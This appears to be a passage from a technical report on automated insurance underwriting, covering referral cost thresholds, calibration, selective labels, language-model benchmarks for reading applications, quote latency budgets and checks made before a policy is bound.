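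An insurer can benefit from boosted trees without relying on an opaque model. Chevalier and Côté (2024), in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, tested boosted trees that each use only one feature or a selected pair, so that an actuary can draw every effect as a curve or a small table. Their predictions were competitive with those of the opaque versions. An insurer can also use boosted trees to find useful combinations of features and add them to a GLM, which keeps the filed rates in their familiar form.

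### When a referral pays for itself

Referral rules should compare what a review costs with what it can save, which requires four quantities:

- p is the chance that automatic acceptance would be wrong, meaning that a full review with all the facts would have led to a decline or different terms.
- L is the average loss to the insurer when it is wrong.
- d is the chance that a review catches the mistake.
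- r is the full cost of a review, including the underwriter's time, any extra records and the profit from applicants who give up waiting.

If the engine accepts the application, the expected loss is p × L. If it refers the application, the insurer pays r and still suffers the mistakes that the underwriter misses, for a total of r + p × (1 − d) × L. Referral is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

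p × d × L > r

Suppose a wrong acceptance costs $2,000 and a $42 review catches 70% of such errors. A review is worthwhile when p, the chance that an acceptance is wrong, is above 42 / (0.7 × 2,000), or 3%. It saves an average of $70, before subtracting its cost, when p is 5%, but only $28 when p is 2%.

Round-number thresholds seem hard to justify with this calculation. If the confidence score in Singh and Bhowmick's prototype were a true probability of being right, its 0.80 threshold would let the engine accept applications with up to a 20% chance of error. With the same L and d, that would make sense only if each review cost $280.

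The threshold for referral should also fall as the amount at stake rises. If the loss from a mistake is proportional to the cover, the threshold for a $1 million life policy should be one-tenth of that for a $100,000 policy. Life insurers apply a crude version of this rule when they set limits on cover, because they assume that above a certain sum almost any chance of error justifies a fuller review.

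The calculation counts only the insurer's money. When the engine wrongly declines a good applicant, the insurer might lose $80 of profit. Under the same formula, a review would then be worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeded 75%. An insurer following this formula would almost never check its automatic declines, although the applicant might lose much more than $80.

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match what happens, so that about three in 100 applications given a 3% chance of error turn out to be mistakes. A model can rank applications perfectly without being calibrated, since halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. But the engine compares p with a fixed threshold, so halving p can change its decision. If the model gives 2% to a group whose true rate is 5%, the engine accepts them all and forgoes a net saving of $28 on each, or $280,000 over 10,000 applications.

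Predictions can match the overall average and still send the wrong applications to the underwriters. Suppose half the applicants have a predicted rate of 2% and a true rate of 5%, while the other half have a predicted rate of 5% and a true rate of 2%. The predicted and true averages are both 3.5%, but the engine refers the wrong half. Chevalier and Côté therefore check claims predictions twice, first comparing the totals and then comparing predicted with actual results within bands of similar predictions. To check p, the insurer needs to know which acceptances were wrong, which it can learn only by checking a sample of them against fuller evidence.

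Suppose that 99 out of 100 wrong acceptances cost $2,000 each and the other costs $300,000. The average cost is now $4,980, and the threshold drops from 3% to about 1.2%. If the insurer examined only 50 wrong acceptances, there would be about a 60% chance of finding none of the expensive ones, and it would then go on using $2,000. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) names rare large losses and long delays before final costs are known as reasons why insurance models are hard to evaluate. An injury claim, for example, can take years to settle.

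A lower threshold helps only if the underwriter can catch the expensive mistakes. If the underwriter catches 70% of the $2,000 mistakes but none of the $300,000 ones, the threshold stays at about 3%. In that case, the insurer would do better to limit the cover or add a question to the form.

### Applicants unlike those in the data

Calibration describes groups of applicants who resemble those in the data. For someone quite unlike them, a prediction of 1% may only reflect how the model extrapolates beyond that data, and no one can tell this from the number alone.

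When Henckaerts and colleagues tested their severity models, one test had training data with cars up to 32 years old and test data with cars up to 37. A model that fitted a smooth curve to car age extended the curve past 32 years, and its measured error jumped. Boosted trees avoid this because their predictions stay flat beyond the last split, so they treat a 37-year-old car much like a 32-year-old one. This prevents absurd prices, but the prediction for a 37-year-old car still isn't based on data about cars that old.

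New categories can be harder to notice. A GLM with yes-or-no features represents each make of car by a 1 in its own column, except for a reference make, which has 0 in all of them. If the software does not recognise a new make and puts 0 in every column, the model prices the car as the reference make, and the output looks normal.

A range check catches the simplest cases. The insurer stores each feature's lowest and highest values in the training data, or its known categories, and the engine refers any application with a value outside them. For a minor feature, the engine could instead cap the value at the limit and continue. A narrower range is sensible where data are thin, because a single 32-year-old car in the training data does not make the model reliable for cars of that age.

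Some applications pass every range check and are still strange. A bicycle shop with two employees is ordinary, and so is a shop with a turnover of $9 million, but a two-person bicycle shop with that turnover is probably a typing error or a different kind of business. A novelty test checks all the features together. One method puts the features on a common scale, measures the new application's average distance to, say, its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data, and refers the application if that distance is greater than for 99.5% of past applications. This threshold sends about one in 200 ordinary applications to an underwriter. At $42 per referral, that costs about $2,100 per 10,000 applications.

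These tests have to run separately from the referral formula because the formula depends on p, which has become unreliable. They also use only the recorded features, so they would miss the bicycle shop's batteries if the form had no question about them.

### The claims an insurer never sees

An insurer eventually learns whether the drivers its engine accepts make claims, but it never learns what would have happened under its own policy with the drivers the engine declines. A declined driver may buy cover from another insurer, which then receives any claims, or may not insure the car at all. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

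Most research on the missing outcomes of rejected applicants concerns lending, where lenders see repayment only on the loans they make. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the lending platform LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejected applications. About 16% of the borrowers (8,644) defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would have been about 2% if every rejected applicant had repaid and about 89% if none had, and the repayment records alone cannot narrow that range.

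The gap can bias the next model. Suppose 1,000 applicants have each had three recent accidents, and 300 of them would claim within a year. Underwriters accept the best 100 after phone calls that aren't recorded in the data, and only 10 of those 100 claim. A model trained on the accepted cases estimates that drivers with three accidents have a 10% chance of claiming. If the engine then accepts all 1,000 without the phone calls, the insurer expects 100 of them to claim, but 300 do.

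The opposite error, declining applicants who should be accepted, can last indefinitely. If a rule declines everyone on a certain street because of old burglaries, the insurer collects no new claims data there, so its later models will have no data showing that the street has become safe.

Testing on accepted applicants also hides these errors. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a model's accuracy for everyone who applies. Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* concludes that small differences between models deserve little weight when the sample is distorted this way. This conclusion applies to some of the comparisons of GLMs and boosted trees, which use only people an insurer already accepted.

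Lenders have tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which assigns estimated outcomes to rejected applicants and adds them to the training data. If the old model supplies the estimates, the new model mostly learns to reproduce its predictions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring outcomes for only some rejected applicants. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* (2026) uses outlier detection, much like a novelty test, to help choose them. Both approaches still depend on assumptions about applicants whose outcomes nobody observed.

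Bücker (2026) explains in *The price of a weak shadow variable* why better statistics may not help. One well-known correction needs a characteristic that predicts the outcome but played no direct part in the decision to accept. A good lender already uses every predictive characteristic it can find. Bücker re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger case, and found no suitable characteristic in either. An insurer whose engine uses all its predictive features would face the same difficulty.

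The more direct remedy is to accept a few applicants the engine would have declined and wait for the results. In experiments on three lending datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2–5% of such applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Approving none scored best on ordinary accuracy, even though approving some improved the quality of the rejections.

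Accepting some applicants who would normally be declined, to learn how they turn out, would probably cost an insurer more than a lender. A lender can lose little more than the amount it lent, while a motor insurer that collects $700 may have to pay for a lifetime of injury care. Claims are also infrequent, which makes their rate hard to estimate from a small sample. Accepting 2% of 10,000 declined drivers gives 200 policies, and if 20 of those drivers claimed in the first year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. The insurer could limit its losses by accepting only applicants just beyond the cut-off and capping their cover, but it would then learn little about those furthest beyond it.

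## Using language models to read and decide applications

Web forms suit car insurance, but a small business is harder to describe in dates, numbers and choices from a list. An application may come with a paragraph about what the firm does, a broker's email and an inspection report, which a person or program must turn into facts that a rule can use. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and write it, can now do much of this reading. In *Submission intake is insurance transformation's biggest headache*, Davis (2026) reports insurance leaders as saying that AI is bringing its first benefits in document reading, though it still stalls in places.

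Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop writes, "We sell and service all kinds of bikes, including electric conversions." A language model can extract the fact that the shop works on electric bicycles, even if the form has no question about it. It could not do this if the owner had written only "bicycle shop". The model can then find the guide's passage on lithium batteries, which may never mention bicycles. It can also detect that the owner has not said where the batteries charge overnight, which the guide's condition depends on. This last ability is the most important for an automatic process, because the engine can then ask the owner or refer the application instead of accepting it.

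### Extracting facts or making the decision

An insurer can have the model fill in fields and leave the decision to ordinary code, or it can give the model the application and the guide and ask for a decision. The speciality grocer from Richardson and colleagues, whose grocery area must stay below 5,000 square feet, shows the difference. With extraction, the process is:

1. The model extracts the leased area (12,000) and the grocery share (50%), ideally with the sentence that supports each.
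2. Code multiplies them to get 6,000.
3. Code compares 6,000 with the limit and declines the application.

If either field is empty, the code searches outside data for the missing information. In another version of the example, the application gives no areas, but property data show a lease of 8,000 square feet, and groceries occupy a third of the premises according to a public description. The grocery area is then about 2,667 square feet, and the shop passes. If no source gives the area, the code refers the case.

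Within its answer, a model that makes the decision itself must work out that the limit applies to the grocery area and not the whole premises, get the arithmetic right, and detect when a number it needs is missing.

Extraction makes mistakes easier to trace, since a wrong decision comes from either a wrong field or a wrong rule. But somebody has to write the rules, and the guide in this study has 778 requirements, with 16 general ones and six more for each of 127 types of business. The code also can't use a fact if nobody created a field for it.

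Singh and Bhowmick use extraction for their hard stops. When they instead gave a language model the whole courier application in a single prompt, the model missed the driver's record, which was in a free-text history, and quoted $5,200.

The fixed rule still depends on what the model extracts, because the rule receives only a count of major violations in three years, which was 3 for the courier. The incidents date from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so whether all three belong in the count depends on when the firm applied, and the code cannot check this without the dates. It would be safer to have the model extract each incident with its date and have the code count those within the three years.

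### A test on 635 applications

Richardson and colleagues' experiment tests what happens when the model makes the decision. They used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guide for small-business policies, then generated five applications for each of the 127 types of business. Student reviewers checked the applications and the expected answers. The researchers compared three designs:

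- **One call.** The model receives the application and a fixed extract of guide material, and returns a decision.
- **Simple retrieval.** Software first searches the guide for passages that resemble the description of the business and adds them to the prompt.
- **Multi-step.** The first step accepts or declines the clear cases. For the rest, a second step identifies what is missing and searches the guide again or looks in simulated outside data. A third step combines facts, such as a floor area and a percentage, before the final decision. Cases that remain unresolved go to a person.

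With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the designs gave the correct decision this often:

| Type of application | One call | Simple retrieval | Multi-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meets every requirement | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| States one violation directly | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that outside data supply | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Lacks a fact that no source supplies | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
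| All 635 applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Mean time per application | 1.64 s | 2.14 s | 4.72 s |

Simple retrieval did not improve overall accuracy. A search can find the clause with the 5,000-square-foot limit, but the model still has to work out that it should halve the floor area. The workflow mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, scored 85.1% in the multi-step system, higher than GPT-5.2 scored with one call.

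The multi-step system improved most on the 127 applications whose decisive fact was not available anywhere. All of these should have been referred to a person, but the model accepted or declined 55 of them when it was called only once per application. The multi-step system wrongly decided 20, or about one in six. That is 35 fewer errors, which is most of its overall reduction of 56. A likely reason is that a model prompted for a decision usually gives one, even when the prompt also allows referral. The multi-step system has a separate step to identify missing information, and it refers the application if a question remains unanswered.

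The multi-step system did slightly worse than a single call on violations that the application states outright, such as a cafe earning 60% of its revenue from alcohol when the guide forbids it. The system got 23 of these 127 cases wrong. Once a model has extracted the 60%, a line of code can apply the limit without error, so fixed rules suit these cases better.

The multi-step system took an average of 4.72 seconds, almost three times as long as one call. That figure probably includes little of the delay that real data suppliers would add, because the outside data were simulated. It also does not show how long the slowest applications took. Richardson and colleagues suggest running the extra steps only when their expected benefit exceeds their cost, so obvious cases would skip them.

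### What the accuracy figures leave out

The 86.5% accuracy figure counts all errors equally. In the earlier referral example, an unnecessary review cost $42 and a wrong acceptance cost $2,000, so an insurer would care more about the kinds of error than the total number. The paper does not report how many errors were wrong acceptances, declines or referrals, but it should be possible to count them from the per-application results released with its code.

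After the reviewers' corrections, the right answer was to accept 127 applications, decline 345 and refer 163. Exactly 127 applications met every requirement, so apparently none in the other four groups should have been accepted. The multi-step system accepted all 127, so its 86 errors were all on applications it should have declined or referred. Depending on how many of those 86 it accepted, the share of its acceptances that were wrong could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

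This mix of answers also inflates some of the scores. A program that accepted the fully compliant applications and declined everything else would score 74%, close to the one-call design's 77.6%. The one-call design could not look up outside data, but it was still right on 80.3% of the applications that depended on a fact in those data. It could have got most of these right simply by declining them. The final set also seems to contain no case like the shop with 2,667 square feet of groceries, where the system must find a hidden fact and then accept. The test would therefore not reveal whether a system fails on such cases, which would lose an insurer good customers.

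Real applications are likely to be harder. A language model wrote both the guide and the applications, so their wording is probably more consistent than that of hurried brokers and a manual that many people have amended. The researchers also adjusted the prompts for each model and do not mention keeping a separate set of applications for this, so some of the accuracy may come from tuning the prompts to the test applications. These problems have little effect on the comparison on unavailable facts, because all three designs were tested on the same applications and the gap was large, but they make 86.5% a poor forecast of accuracy at an insurer.

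The study also scored how similar the systems' explanations were in meaning to the reviewers' reasons. The multi-step system came closest, scoring 0.779 compared with 0.709 for a single model call. But this score can miss errors that affect the decision. An explanation that gives the grocery area as 4,000 square feet would score as similar to one that gives 6,000, although only the larger area justifies declining the application.

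### Adding a critic

Another way to catch errors is to have a second model call look for faults in the first one's answer. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a recommendation and a critic checks each stated fact against the submission and the guide. The first agent revises its draft once, and a human underwriter then decides. The output format has no field that could bind a policy.

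In Roy and Singh's test on 500 cases, the critic raised accuracy from 92% to 96% and cut the share of cases with unsupported claims from 11.3% to 3.8%. Roy and Singh also report the costliest error separately, which Richardson and colleagues do not. Recommendations to bind risks that the insurer should not have taken fell from 18 to 5. The critic helped most on complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%, and made almost no difference on simple ones. In a separate test with 30 deliberately contradictory applications, the system flagged 27 with the critic and 13 without it.

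Roy and Singh also describe two example cases. In one, a restaurant said on its application that it did not serve alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The critic flagged the conflict, and the revised recommendation made cover conditional on resolving it. The other case concerned original wiring in a 1970 apartment building. These examples show how the critic is meant to work, but only the 500 cases provide measured rates.

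The source of the correct answers for those cases is unclear. Roy and Singh took the cases from a dataset by Snorkel AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI models, and describe the answers as the consensus of experienced underwriters. Snorkel's researchers give a different account of what appears to be the same material. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), they report that a language model invented the applicants, rules produced the reference answers, and professional underwriters judged whether the tasks were realistic. The six kinds of task include classifying a business and choosing a deductible, but not deciding whether to bind a policy. Roy and Singh do not explain how they derived binding decisions from such tasks. The improvement from the critic is plausible, but an insurer would need that explanation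 before relying on the counts of 18 and 5.

The system is also too slow for a customer waiting at a screen. Roy and Singh report a median of 20 minutes per case with the critic and 15 without, compared with 120 for manual work. The underwriter's review takes another 5 to 10 minutes. The system would still save an underwriter time on a complicated account.

### Keeping private data on local machines

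Singh and Bhowmick designed their system partly to protect privacy. A small language model on the insurer's own hardware reads the application, and a stronger model in the cloud receives only anonymised scores and results. Names and driving offences stay on the insurer's machines.

In testing, the full system showed little advantage over a single prompt to the cloud model. It got 14 of the 20 cases right, and the single prompt got 15. The single prompt missed one of the six hard stops, the courier, but got six of the ten cases that called for softer judgement right, while the full system got four. In the full system, the small local model handled much of that judgement, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of using a weaker model. The full system averaged 268.8 seconds per case, mostly because of the local model, while the single prompt took 6.4 seconds.

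### House rules and newer models

Insurers' guides often depart from common industry practice, and language models can follow the common practice instead. Dsouza and colleagues tested 13 models on 300 tasks for a fictional insurer. In 58% to 66% of cases where they were asked which other cover to offer, two smaller OpenAI models recommended products that are common elsewhere but that the insurer did not sell. Accuracy also fell when the insurer's rules produced a surprising answer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost every time on the least surprising tasks but only 66% of the time on the most surprising ones.

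The same model can also give different answers to the same application. When Dsouza and colleagues repeated the tasks up to four times with two of the best models and counted only those answered correctly every time, the score fell by about 20%. An insurer that lets a model decide therefore loses some of the consistency of fixed rules, unless it tests for varying answers and refers the applications that produce them.

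Newer models have since overtaken those used in all three system papers. The best score on Snorkel AI's original benchmark has reached 91%, and the company's *SnorkelUnderwrite* page now marks that benchmark as archived. The benchmark's harder successor, also from Snorkel AI, tests underwriting decisions on incomplete evidence scattered across several sources, and the best listed score is 30.5%, by Grok 4.7. This suggests that newer models still have the difficulty with missing facts that Richardson and colleagues found, though the lower score doesn't mean that models have become worse, because the two benchmarks set different tasks.

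## Meeting the time limit, and what happens when data arrive late

An insurer that advertises an instant decision may be timing the model's calculation, the return of a quote, or the whole purchase up to a bound policy. The calculation can take a few milliseconds. A quote usually takes a large part of a second, and a purchase takes at least as long as the customer needs to read the terms and pay. Most of the wait for a quote is spent requesting outside data, so an engine that is running out of time is most likely to skip those requests or cut them short.

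### From a model's answer to a bound policy

The boosted-tree models that some insurers use in pricing have very low latency (the time between a request and its answer). *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) reports 1.9 milliseconds per prediction on a single processor core, and *Deep Embedding Forest* (2017) reports about 0.2 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time needed to get data to the model. Language models are far slower. The agents in Singh and Bhowmick's prototype took a median of 39 to 110 seconds per task.

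Producing a quote takes longer than making a prediction. AXA UK sends 30 million car insurance quotes a day to comparison sites and brokers, each in less than half a second, according to Microsoft's *AXA UK sets the pace on insurance quotes with Azure Machine Learning* (2022). AXA required its new pricing system to answer within 200 ms while handling 400 quotes a second. Its engineers reached 130 ms in tests, but the system was not yet live. The AA, a British motoring organisation that also sells insurance, adds outside data to an application and prices it in 400 ms, according to Actian's *Real-time analytics delivers split-second responses for insurance quotes*. Microsoft and Actian both sell the technology they describe, and neither gives a time for the slowest quotes.

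Completing a purchase takes several more steps. Socotra, which sells policy administration software, ran a load test with separate requests to create and validate an account, then to create, validate, price, underwrite, accept and issue a policy. In the full run, 95% of requests took less than 300 ms. Eight requests of 300 ms each add up to 2.4 seconds, not counting the customer's time or any wait for outside data.

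Some checks come after the sale. Craig and Jackson's *10 million insurance quotes per hour* reports that Bedford Insurance, a customer of the British software firm CDL, used fraud-detection software to help cut its average policy issue period from 43 days to 18. That period probably includes validating what the customer said. A customer can therefore get a price in under a second and still be waiting for the paperwork two weeks later.

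### A budget of 550 milliseconds

Suppose an insurer gives its engine this budget for a car insurance quote:

| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Match the applicant to outside records | 60 ms |
| Request outside data, all at once | 400 ms |
| Compute the features | 20 ms |
| Run the model | 10 ms |
| Apply the rules | 10 ms |
| Calculate the price | 30 ms |
| Store a record of the decision | 20 ms |
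| Total | 550 ms |

The data requests take up 73% of the time budget and the model less than 2%. A model ten times faster would save only 9 ms.

The engine sends all its requests at once and moves on when the last answer arrives or 400 ms have passed, whichever comes first. If four suppliers answer in 120, 180, 250 and 350 ms, the engine waits 350 ms and returns the quote in 500 ms, including 150 ms for its other work. If it sent the requests one after another, it would wait 900 ms for the same answers and take 1,050 ms in total, or 1,750 ms if every supplier used the full 400 ms.

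Some data requests have to wait for others. An engine can't order a driving record without a licence number. If an insurer buys that number from a data supplier to spare the applicant a question, the engine has to wait for the number before it can order the record. CDL's platform also works in stages. It collects extra data about the shopper, then passes the enquiry to brokers, who forward it to the insurers on their panels. Because a large insurer is on many panels, one shopper's enquiry can reach it more than 50 times.

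This repetition makes it useful to cache recent answers, which means storing them for reuse. The insurer could request the shopper's claims history once and reuse it for the other enquiries that arrive over the next few minutes.

### Why the slowest requests matter

Suppose a supplier answers 98 of every 100 requests in 100 ms and the other two in 3 seconds. Its average is 158 ms, well under a 400 ms cap, but 2% of its answers come too late. The median, or 50th percentile, is only 100 ms, but the 99th percentile is 3 seconds, which reveals the problem. Engineers call the latency of the slowest requests, such as the slowest 1%, tail latency.

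An engine that needs data from every supplier has to wait for the slowest one, so each extra supplier makes a delay more likely. If an application needs ten parallel requests, each with an independent 1% chance of being late, 9.6% of applications will have at least one late response (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Cutting that to 1% would require each supplier to be late only about once in 1,000 requests.

*The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) sets out this arithmetic for Google's services. In its example, a server usually answers in 10 ms but takes a second one time in 100, and a request that needs answers from 100 such servers takes more than a second 63% of the time. In a real Google service, the 99th-percentile time was 10 ms for a single request to finish, 70 ms for 95% of the requests to finish and 140 ms for all of them, so half of the 140 ms was spent waiting for the last 5%.

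The 9.6% figure is correct only if the delays are independent. If all ten answers come through one network connection that fails 1% of the time, only 1% of applications are delayed, but those applications lose every outside check.

Google's remedies only partly suit insurers. A hedged request goes to a second copy of the data when the first is slow, and the program uses whichever answer comes first. In one Google test, this cut the 99.9th percentile response time from 1,800 ms to 74 ms with 2% more requests. An insurer can do the same with its own databases, but a state's driving records may have only one source. Dean and Barroso point out that caching does little for the slowest requests unless the cache can hold everything users might ask for. An insurer's cache can't, because the first request for a new applicant's data still has to go to the supplier.

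Google also sometimes returns search results before every server has responded. The chance that any particular server holds the best result is below one in 1,000, so users rarely lose much. But an insurer that makes a decision without a response from a claims database may miss an accident that no other source shows.

An engine stops waiting for data when it reaches a timeout. According to AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, Amazon's engineers first choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, which cut off requests that would have succeeded. For a rate of 0.1%, they set the timeout at the 99.9th percentile of the other service's latency. But when an insurer quotes on a comparison site, the site sets the deadline, and the suppliers' latency then determines how many answers the insurer loses.

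Asking again is risky when the supplier is overloaded. If five layers of software each try three times, the database at the bottom receives 243 times its normal load.

### What the engine can do without an answer

An engine that reaches its limit with an answer missing has six main options:

| Response | Main cost | When it means accepting without the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait longer | Some customers leave, or the quote misses the site's deadline | Never, if the answer arrives before binding |
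| Use a stored answer | It leaves out anything that has happened since | When the stored answer is too old to show what the check is for |
| Insert a default | The price is wrong for anyone who differs from the default | When the policy binds before the real answer arrives |
| Quote provisionally | Some customers leave when the price changes | When the engine can bind at the provisional price |
| Refer to an underwriter | Staff time and a longer wait | When the underwriter decides without getting the missing data |
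| Decline | The insurer loses good customers, and they lose an offer | Never, but the applicant is refused because of a supplier's delay |

Stored data can get much older than intended. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes a test system that recalculated a stored feature only when a new message about it arrived. When the messages stopped, the feature's age grew without limit.

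NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025), a template for state laws from an association of US state legislators, limits how old credit data can be. Under it, an insurer may not refuse someone or charge them more because of credit information unless the report or score dates from within 90 days of the policy being written or renewed. A 90-day limit would be much too loose for accident data, because an older record would miss a crash that happened last week.

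Provisional quotes are common in US car insurance. According to Verisk's *Where is the personal auto market and how did we get here*, the first price often relies on little more than the applicant's own answers, and the insurer gives a second price after checking them. The price goes up for about a third of prospects. Verisk sells data for checking applicants earlier, so it has an interest in making late checks look costly, but Socotra also reports that customers drop out when the final price differs from the estimate. The insurer does at least complete the check before it takes on the risk.

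Whether to wait depends on how often the missing data would change the decision. In the earlier referral example, a wrong acceptance cost $2,000 and a good policy earned $80. Suppose the late claims history would justify declining 5% of applicants. Binding without it loses an average of $24 per policy, because 95% × $80 − 5% × $2,000 = −$24. If waiting three more seconds drives away one applicant in ten, the insurer makes an average of about $68 for each person who applied. With these figures, skipping the check is more profitable only if fewer than about one applicant in 250 would be declined because of it.

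A fallback is a substitute method that runs only when the normal one fails. Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. Jacob Gabrielson, an Amazon engineer, explains in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* that fallback code is hard to test and can contain a fault that goes unnoticed for months or years. Around 2001, Amazon's website read shipping times from caches and used a database as the fallback if a cache failed. After some months, all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The load took down the whole website and halted Amazon's warehouses worldwide.

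Gabrielson recommends fetching data in advance or running the backup method all the time. Insurers can fetch data early for renewals, because they know weeks ahead whose records they will need. For new applications, an insurer could regularly have the engine make a trial decision without one supplier's data and compare it with the real decision. This would test the backup code and show how much the missing data affect decisions.

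### Why lateness isn't random

Delays often depend on where the applicant lives. SambaSafety's *US MVR State Fees* (2025), a price list for driving records, lists Hawaii's records as available only overnight, while Arizona's three-year record costs $6 instantly or $5 overnight. *Motor Vehicle Reports Samba Safety* (Nelson), a help page for people ordering these records, includes Oregon and Hawaii among the places without instant results, where the wait can be 2 to 10 days. An engine with a 400 ms cap would never receive such a record in time, so it would apply a default meant for occasional failures to every driver in Hawaii.

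Some people's records are also harder to find. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) checked matching software against 62,000 pairs of Indiana records reviewed by hand. Accuracy varied by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and tended to be lower where information was missing or contradictory. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* examined English hospital data on children in intensive care. The algorithm missed 4.1% of true matches and made false matches at a rate of 0.2%. Errors affected ethnic minority patients more.

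These studies measured failed matches in health data, not delays in answering insurers. But insurers' suppliers match people by similar identifiers, so they probably miss some of the same people. A supplier that has to try a former surname or an old address will also take longer to answer.

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 applicants are easy to match, and their claims histories arrive late 1% of the time. The other 1,000 have recently moved or changed their names, and their histories arrive late 20% of the time. When a history is late, the engine adds $60 to the price. If 70% of the people in each group with late histories have a clean record, the engine overcharges 63 of the easily matched applicants, or 0.7%, and 140 of the others, or 14%. The overall rate of about 2% doesn't show that overcharging is 20 times as common among people who have recently moved or changed their names.

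With a default of "no claims", the insurer makes the opposite mistake and undercharges applicants with bad records. Anyone who discovers that misspelling a name produces a clean record then has a reason to do so.

When a credit score is missing, NCOIL's model law gives the insurer three choices. The insurer can treat the person as having neutral credit, leave credit out of the decision, or, if it presents evidence that the missing score is related to risk, use another treatment approved by the state's insurance commissioner. The model law doesn't mention scores that arrive late, though an insurer with no score at its deadline is in much the same position. Neutral treatment stops the insurer from penalising people who have never borrowed, but it makes someone with excellent credit pay more than they should if their score is late.

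Late answers often arrive eventually, so the insurer can keep each one, work out the price the applicant should have had, and compare that with the price the default produced. It needs to do this separately for each state and type of applicant, because the overall rate of late answers could be low even if some groups receive the default often.

### When speed is worth having

Price-comparison sites generate about 80% of the new-business quotes on CDL's platform, and they set a time limit for quotes. Actian reports that British sites also list the fastest insurers at the top. *The AA achieves sub-second insurance quotes and top comparison-site rankings*, a summary of the same case, puts the limit at two seconds and says that sites drop or demote later quotes. Both accounts promote Actian's software, and neither names the sites.

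If the limit is two seconds, a quote that takes 1.9 seconds is worth far more than one that takes 2.1, but cutting the time from 550 ms to 450 ms gains little unless the site ranks quotes by speed. The insurer might do better to use the spare time to wait for a slower data supplier. It can't use all the spare time, because brokers and software platforms take up part of the two seconds.

An industry speaker quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Accelerated Underwriting Could Close The Life Insurance Gap* estimated that 20% to 25% of life insurance applicants drop out during a traditional process of 30 to 40 days, and that cutting the time dramatically would raise the share who end up with a policy from 75% to about 95%. These estimates are a good argument for shortening the process from a month to a day, but they are little evidence of the benefit of shortening it from a day to a second.

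An insurer can get much better evidence by waiting a day. About 20% of the electronic health records in MIB's network arrive in under five minutes and about 80% within 24 hours, according to Munich Re, MIB's partner. Searches return a record for only 53% of applicants, so an insurer would have a record for roughly 11% of its applicants after five minutes and about 42% after a day.

Munich Re also studied what these records add when an insurer orders them at the start, in place of prescription and medical claims data. In a sample of 144 life applications, all with a health record, underwriters could decide 86% of cases, compared with 66% under the usual accelerated process. In the 92 cases they could decide under both processes, the health record led to a more cautious decision 12% of the time and a less cautious one 1% of the time. An insurer with a five-minute limit would miss most of the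 records that led to those changes.

### Speed or skipped checks

Some critics of instant underwriting blame its speed, while others blame the checks that insurers skip to achieve it. A delay without additional checks would not change the decisions, as when an engine finishes in 550 ms and then waits an hour to show the result. Similarly, a process that treats a missing claims history as a clean one is no safer if it takes a week than if it is instant.

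The gains in Munich Re's study and in Richardson and colleagues' test of language models also came from extra evidence, and the extra time helped only by allowing that evidence to be used. A tight deadline is dangerous mainly because it forces the engine to proceed before the data it requested have arrived.

Speed creates some risks even when the engine completes every check. A shopper who gets instant quotes can keep changing the stated job or mileage until the price falls, which would be tedious if each quote took a day. Craig and Jackson report that some consumers try to game the system, and CDL sells software that scans quote requests across the market for signs of fraud. Mistakes also spread faster. At the 400 quotes a second that AXA required of its new system, a wrong price factor would affect 240,000 quotes in ten minutes.

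## Binding the policy and stopping a faulty engine

A price that is too low costs an insurer nothing until a customer accepts it. The insurer then owes cover, usually for a year, and the law lets it reverse only some kinds of mistake. An engine therefore needs a last set of checks just before it binds a policy, and the insurer needs a way to stop the engine when those checks miss an error.

### What must hold before cover begins

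The engine should confirm six things:

- The quote is still valid. It has not expired, the customer's answers have not changed, and the insurer has not withdrawn the version of the engine that produced it.
- The engine has authority to accept this kind of risk, in this place and for this amount.
- The policy fits under the accumulation limits, which cap how much the insurer could lose in one place or one event.
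- The customer has agreed to the terms and the start date.
- The customer has paid, or has accepted a payment plan.
- The engine has saved a record of the answers, the outside data, the versions of the model and rules, the price and the terms. If it binds first and the save then fails, the insurer has a policy it cannot explain.

An insurer can easily breach an accumulation limit when several servers bind policies at once. Suppose it will cover at most $50 million of property in one valley and has already bound $49.6 million. Two applications arrive together, each for $300,000. Each server calculates that $400,000 remains and binds its policy, and the total reaches $50.2 million. To prevent this, the first server has to reserve its $300,000 before binding, which leaves only $100,000 for the second.

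### When another firm holds the authority

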